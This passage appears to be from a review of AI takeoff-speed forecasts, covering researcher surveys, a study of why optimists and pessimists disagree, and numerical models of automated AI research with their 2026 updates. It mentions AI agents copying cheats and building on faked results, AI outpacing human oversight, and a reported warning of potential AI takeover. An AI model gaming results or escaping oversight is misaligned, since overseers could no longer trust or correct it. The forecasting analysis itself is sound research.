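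The paper presents all this as exploration, not as a prediction of a particular path, but it reports a decline in the belief that fast takeoff is the most likely kind. The comparison is with other people's surveys and writings rather than an earlier round of the same questions, so differences in wording or sample could explain the decline.

### Reading speed from expected dates

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

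"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

One could estimate a takeoff speed from such dates. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, or by about 2042. A takeoff starting then would last five years if it ended when machines could do every *task*, but 74 years if it ended when they could do every *occupation*, which respondents forecast for 2116. The two endpoints are nearly the same, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart, but suspect that the way they framed the questions was a major reason.

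The expected wait also depended on how the question was worded. The combined estimate put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when respondents had to name the year, and 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

To learn how long people expect takeoff to last, a survey has to ask each person for the interval. Even with perfectly worded questions, the gap between two average dates isn't the average length of a takeoff. If two respondents both expect takeoff to last one year, but one expects it to start in 2030 and the other in 2060, any forecast that pools their answers will put some chance on a start in 2030 and an end in 2061, which neither believes.

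Another question in the survey is more informative about the causes of speed. Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if each of five inputs had been halved separately. Respondents considered all five important, but thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or the progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least.

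This supports the view that computing power will be a bottleneck, because AI researchers would multiply research labour, which respondents rated comparatively low. The support is weak because the question was about halving the number of human researchers, whereas a takeoff would multiply research labour perhaps a thousandfold, which nobody has experienced. Opinions also varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

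The 2023 survey is already dated, though according to Sarma and colleagues it was still the most recent large one in early 2026. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and it solved one within three. An early success doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but researchers who had expected it around 2050 would presumably now answer many other questions differently.

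### What divides optimists from pessimists

Average answers don't show why people disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (*Why They Disagree*, 2026) studied the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to split each argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which are those that don't follow from another disagreement.

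In the debate about human extinction and similar catastrophes, causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, facts 19%, and values 11%, although facts were 39% of the premises. The two sides disagree mainly about what AI will do next and why, more than about the facts of present AI or what would be desirable.

Koçak and colleagues compare the views of Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and identify takeoff speed as one of their root disagreements. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would let developers improve their safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves, and he thinks nobody could guarantee that such a system would stay safe permanently. Four other disagreements between the two follow from this one.

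Even if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about speed, they would still have two other disagreements. LeCun thinks many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and that people will find countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy answers that there is no second chance after extinction, so a slow takeoff would remove only part of his worry.

Across all the guests, the most common mechanisms on each side often concern different factors:

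| Side | Mechanism | Arguments that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people | 14 |
| Pessimists | Technology outpaces human oversight | 11 |
| Optimists | No credible route leads to superintelligence soon | 10 |
| Optimists | AI is designed, not evolved, so it lacks the drives that would make it dangerous | 6 |

When a pessimist argues that oversight can't keep up and an optimist replies that superintelligence isn't close, the pessimist is discussing control and the optimist is discussing technical barriers. Both could be right if takeoff starts late and then goes fast.

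The counts show how often guests chosen by one podcast host used an argument, not how strong the argument is. The study also pools eight years of conversations, so a claim from 2018 that superintelligence is far off may be paired with a reply from 2025. Two human reviewers checked whether the language models had extracted 200 arguments correctly and had no reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check whether the root disagreements were the right ones.

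The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that beliefs about barriers and beliefs about control are correlated. It didn't ask about takeoff speed, but respondents rated their agreement with related statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
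| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers thought fewer ideas were missing than the others did, and expected AI to be harder to control. If such beliefs are correlated, combining average answers will misrepresent what people think. Suppose half of a group believes both that few barriers remain and that control is hard, and the other half believes neither. Each belief has 50% support, so someone who treated them as independent would conclude that a quarter of the group holds both, when half does.

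Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. The averages for safety researchers probably come from seven people, since each average is a multiple of one seventh, and most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety concepts. Field concludes that these concepts need to be explained better, but people who think AGI is distant have little reason to read about its dangers, so their lack of concern may explain why they know so little.

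### One takeoff with several labels

These works don't mean the same thing by a fast takeoff. Consider one that takes AI from human level to superintelligence in six months.

| Work | How it would classify six months |
|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Soft if people have time to intervene, hard if they don't |
| *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* | Depends on how fast the economy grows afterwards |
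| Kilian and colleagues | Moderate |
| LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute, in Koçak and colleagues | Gradual only if safety measures keep up |

The survey by Kilian and colleagues classes a takeoff lasting months as moderate, so its rating of 45 for fast takeoff leaves out most of the fast takeoffs that forecasters now discuss. Both moderate options had higher ratings. The 45 is not comparable with Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60% for a software intelligence explosion, because the two figures are for different events.

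Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Checking whose forecasts have been accurate cannot yet settle the matter, because too few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their target dates.

They recommend asking conditional questions, which would also suit takeoff. A survey could ask how long takeoff would last if the supply of chips stayed fixed, and how long if it doubled every seven months. Someone who answered "two years" and "one year" would show how much they think chips matter, whether or not they expect a shortage. A survey could ask similar pairs of questions about a missing breakthrough or a 60-day wait before each new model could do research.

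## Numerical models of takeoff

Modellers can use a numerical model to answer conditional questions of this kind, such as how much longer takeoff would last if the supply of chips were fixed and nothing else changed. The equations calculate the length of takeoff from the modeller's guesses about how hard the remaining tasks are, how quickly research gets harder and how well AI can replace researchers. Since these guesses are uncertain, modellers usually run the equations many times with inputs drawn from ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and report how widely the answers vary.

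Technical barriers take up most of the equations. Groups of agents appear as extra labour, and control hardly appears at all.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy treats takeoff like a journey, whose duration is the distance divided by the average speed. He measured both in effective compute, which for the largest training run is

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

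The distance is the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson guessed that the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. He had only weak evidence, from biology and machine learning, and thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

To estimate the speed, he first supposed that AI did none of the research. Rising investment would multiply effective compute about fivefold a year at first, then 2.5-fold once a single training run could no longer take a growing share of the world's AI chips. At an average of about 3.2-fold a year, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years, a 10-fold gap two years, and a 100-million-fold gap 16 years.

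The full model adds a feedback loop:

1. Companies spend more on research, chips and training.
2. The resulting AI takes over some of the tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy.
3. Software and hardware improve faster, and higher output pays for larger training runs.
4. The larger runs produce AI that can take over more tasks.

Davidson reported how the answer changed as he added parts to the model.

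| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, no automation | 8 years |
| More careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks, no automation | 12 years |
| The same, with automation | 5 years |
| Inputs drawn from ranges | 4 years |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

Automation made the biggest difference, shortening takeoff from 12 years to five. Drawing the inputs from ranges also shortened takeoff, because it involved removing impossible combinations. For example, if human-level AI needs little compute, the compute gap below it can't be huge. Removing the impossible cases cut the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

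The simulations gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about ten months and a 10% chance of one longer than 12.5 years. Most of those shorter than a year occurred either because the gap was small enough for developers to cross by moving more of the world's chips to one training run, or because AI had already automated much of AI research when takeoff began. The model could not represent sudden jumps or delays in training and deployment well, so Davidson used his judgement to widen the range to a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

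Davidson's model assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020, so it treats every technical barrier, even a missing idea, only as a need for more compute. His median date for human-level AI was 2043, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms improved faster than he expected, and that his model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs. It adds investors who respond to AI progress, and costs that slow the building of new capital and computing capacity.

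### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have come up several times already, published its current model in December 2025. Davidson had followed the automation of tasks across the economy. The newer model follows one leading company's AI research, through these milestones:

- With an Automated Coder, the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
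- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.
- A superintelligence is further above the best people than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The group usually measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so its clock starts earlier than Bostrom's.

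Progress in the model depends on the number and quality of experiments the company can run. The number depends on coding labour and computing power, and the quality depends on "research taste", which covers choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The first version assumed that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI takes over from people once its taste is better than theirs.

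METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, assumes that coding is automated task by task along an S-shaped curve. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at about 0.33 between coding tasks, so a few tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. It sets the elasticity between labour and compute at about 0.87, within the range of 0.83 to 1 that Davidson considers probable.

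Once AI does all the research, extra coding labour adds little because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs then come from improvements in AI's research taste. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or coders. The group calls this a taste-only singularity, and it happened in 38% of the December simulations. With median inputs, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. If research speed rises in proportion to software efficiency, as Eth and Davidson assume, this slowdown corresponds to returns to research of about 0.8, just below the threshold for runaway growth.

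Takeoff could still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps getting more chips. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model's chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence was 26% within one year and 43% within three. He used his judgement to raise these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the economy.

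The group had built an earlier model for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Comparing the two models shows how much an omission can matter. With median inputs, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder arrives about five years later in the new model than in the old one.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Early automation speeds up research less, partly because research gets harder | About 2 years |
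| Experiments need computing power | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | About 1 year |

The group discovered that its old equations ignored diminishing returns to research, and that a bug exaggerated the help from early AI. So most of the five years came from correcting the equations and their assumptions, and little from news about AI.

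### How the forecasts moved in 2026

After that, the forecasters moved their dates closer to the present in response to news about AI. The table gives each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder, after judgement-based adjustments.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
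| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The main reason for the April change was METR's chart of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

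Nobody knows, though, what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether the trend should curve upwards. Kwa found that changing one input governing the curve could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August the group therefore added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates *uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the uplift method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

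Its simplest form needs only three numbers. If uplift is *u* today, has to reach 20 for an Automated Coder, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then

months remaining = *d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed that AI had made programmers twice as fast (*u* = 2) and that *u* − 1 doubled every five months (*d* = 5). At that rate, the Automated Coder would arrive after 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028. If AI had made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the wait would be 33 months. It would be 15 months if *u* − 1 doubled every three and a half months, the figure the group calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction. The inputs are partly staff's impressions of their own speed, which METR distrusts.

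All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have subconsciously leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

The August version also simulated the time it takes to retrain a model before it can benefit from new algorithms. Earlier versions had applied each software improvement immediately, as in the equations Ord criticised. Adding the delay made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that real research has other delays missing from the equations, so in a quarter of his simulations he allowed no takeoff shorter than six months.

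### The update of 10 November

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then concluded that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied a less than 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

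Two simple calculations match the rounded figure of 1.7. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. If AI instead accounts for 80% of the extra pace in METR's 1.9-fold benchmark estimate, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The choice between these methods matters much less than METR's uncertainty about the overall multiplier.

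Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways. The table gives central estimates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
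| Extend the growth in uplift per point of Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming that software can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that fit a multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. Several rely on METR's assessment or on self-reports from Anthropic and its staff, so an error in either source would shift several rows together.

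For the last row, the group ran the old model with its old inputs and discarded every simulation that did not match the new multiplier. The remaining simulations have unusual inputs. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. In preliminary tests that Halstead cited in August, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

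Filtering helps if the old model had the right equations but the wrong inputs. If an equation is wrong, filtering selects the inputs that best compensate for the error. Adding a second condition, that AI's multiplier had been 1.2 in May, gave later dates because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in a typical simulation that fits only the November figure.

The authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

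The modelers considered whether different inputs or different equations could explain why their model was wrong, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Part of the error may come from how the model links capability to usefulness. They infer that each additional point on the capabilities index has recently multiplied research uplift by more than the point before it. If so, a model that assumes a steadier relationship would have underestimated how much AI helped research, even if it was right about how capable AI was.

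### How *AI 2027* has done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions and judged in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the group had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
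| 85% on a programming benchmark by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | Reached by October |
| Steady growth in the length of coding tasks AI can complete | 1.04 times the predicted pace on one curve, 0.66 on another |

The last row has two results because the group's published graph contained a mistake. Progress was on schedule compared with the curve that a central run of the model would have produced, but well behind the published curve.

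In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of that pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its account of the start of the year. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

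Uplift was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario in August, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Yet in November, uplift was the measure that put reality ahead of the scenario. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, a simulation that roughly reproduces the scenario reaches a multiplier of 1.7 only in about April 2027, five months later than the group now thinks it happened. Uplift could have risen that much in three months, but much of the apparent rise may reflect a change in what the group knew, since METR had seen data that outsiders had not.

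### Who changed their minds, and who didn't

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind after three months of watching AI solve mathematical problems.

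He accepts that AI has mostly solved problems that people posed and has not founded new branches of mathematics. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a laboratory can use whatever improves training without a theory of why it works. His other evidence is Anthropic's report that its model Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This share rose much faster than one would expect from Davidson's loop, although leading work isn't the same as doing it without people.

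Christiano's new forecast is the more surprising, because he wrote the best-known case for a slow takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The 6 to 12 months is a warning about what could happen on the present path, not a median date for any milestone. An AI might also be able to take over before it surpassed people in every field.

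Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many people reacted so strongly to METR's report because they had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Whether it compounds is a separate question from whether it has begun. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into links and asks what the new evidence reveals about each:

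1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
2. More labour produces more research, if computing power for experiments doesn't run out. Davidson changed his view of this link only slightly, because a shortage could still appear later.
3. More research produces more capable AI. Some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which suggests that this link is somewhat stronger too.

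He concludes that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, and that an explosion afterwards is moderately more likely. He also argues that sceptics who accept that progress has sped up, but deny that AI labour caused it, have to believe that research effort now yields more than before, which would also strengthen the loop.

Sceptics can still reply to Davidson that the company may simply have put more chips into experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause but did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that with experiment compute at twice its trend level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI's help had not changed.

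On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute would account for 31% of the doubling in pace, and other causes would still have to contribute a factor of about 1.6. That 31% is more than the 20% METR left for all causes other than AI, but well short of the half Tadepalli expects. Experiment compute would have to have grown further above its trend to explain half.

His objection to the reported uplift is stronger. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.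 The two uplift figures aren't quite comparable, because the OpenAI figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed and comes from a different company. Even so, those two differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.3 and 7.

He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI's help with research determined which company leads, he would have expected DeepMind to fall further behind.

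Tadepalli's most basic disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about what happens after AI research is automated. In the group's model, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI is one more stage of AI research. People with longer timelines think this step may depend on slow outside inputs, such as data from other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its findings provide no evidence about the step. Someone could accept everything in the November update up to the automated researcher and still expect years to pass before AI outperformed doctors, lawyers and engineers.

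### What each model contains

Kwa's simpler model has eight inputs where the AI Futures Model has 33, so it is easier to see where each factor enters. Research output is

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*

where *L* is human labour, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *C* is computing power. Dividing by 1 − *f* allows for people concentrating on the tasks that remain. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and compute. Software efficiency *S* then improves at the rate

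d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

and a higher *β* means that research gets harder faster. Finally, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows.

Kwa's median estimate was that AI research would be 99% automated in 2032, with research output 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035. He deliberately made the model cautious by assuming that AI never automates all research and that its research taste never becomes superhuman, so the model can't show the last and fastest part of takeoff. The results depended most on *β* and on how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

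This model would not have predicted METR's November findings either. With middle values for its inputs, it predicts that AI makes researchers about 2.2 times as productive by October 2026, whereas Cotra's calculation implies at least 4 times at the start of the acceleration.

| | Technical barriers | Many agents | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Extra compute between 20% and 100% of tasks; research gets harder | As many copies as the available compute can run | Left out |
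| *GATE* | Compute needed to automate tasks; costs of expanding quickly | AI labour across the economy | Left out |
| AI Futures Model | Tasks AI can't yet do, research taste, experiment compute, retraining time | Coding labour with diminishing returns | Outside the equations: forecasts assume the fastest feasible progress |
| Kwa's simpler model | Share of tasks AI can't do; research gets harder | Human labour freed for the remaining tasks | Outside the equations |

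None of the models accounts well for the possibility that advanced AI still needs a breakthrough. If it does, they probably predict its arrival too early, because they extend trends that would stall without the breakthrough. They may also predict too slow a takeoff afterward. Kokotajlo raised this concern in December 2025, when his model linked later arrival with slower takeoff. He suspected the opposite, because huge amounts of computing power would already be available when a late breakthrough came, and AI would probably use it inefficiently at first, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

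The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model represent physical production only as a fixed forecast of how many chips a company will have. This makes long takeoffs look more likely than they should, because AI could help design chips and build factories during a takeoff that lasts several years. Halstead corrected for this by capping some of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years. Leaving out the supply of data probably makes long takeoffs look less likely than they should, and Lifland lengthened his timelines partly for that reason.

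Models that treat agents as labour account for duplicated work but not much else that groups do. In the AI Futures Model, a thousand more agents write more code, but they don't choose better experiments than one agent would. The model underestimates takeoff speed if groups can reach better judgements than their members, as Bostrom's collective superintelligence would, and overestimates it if agents copy one another's cheats and build on faked results. The models also follow either a single leading project or the economy as a whole, so they can't show whether rivals would copy the leader's methods and keep up.

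Kwa's equation could include control as a limit on *f*. Suppose a developer requires that people do 5% of the research, as review, so that *f* can't exceed 0.95. If *α* is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, automation can then raise research output to at most 1.8 times what people would produce with the same computing power. Without the limit, output would be 2.5 times as high at 99% automation and 6.3 times at 99.99%. Leaving control out of the model therefore makes a large difference only when AI can do nearly all of the research.

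The effect could be larger in the AI Futures Model. Its fastest takeoffs depend on AI choosing the experiments, which is among the hardest work for people to check. A developer that trusted AI to write all the code but had its own staff choose the experiments would hold research taste at the human level and rule out a taste-only singularity. In August, Halstead raised the related possibility that AI's reliability and alignment might become the bottleneck even for automating code, in which case uplift would stop following its trend. The trend already includes any reduction in uplift from these problems so far, but it can't show how large the reduction would be once AI could do the rest of the work.
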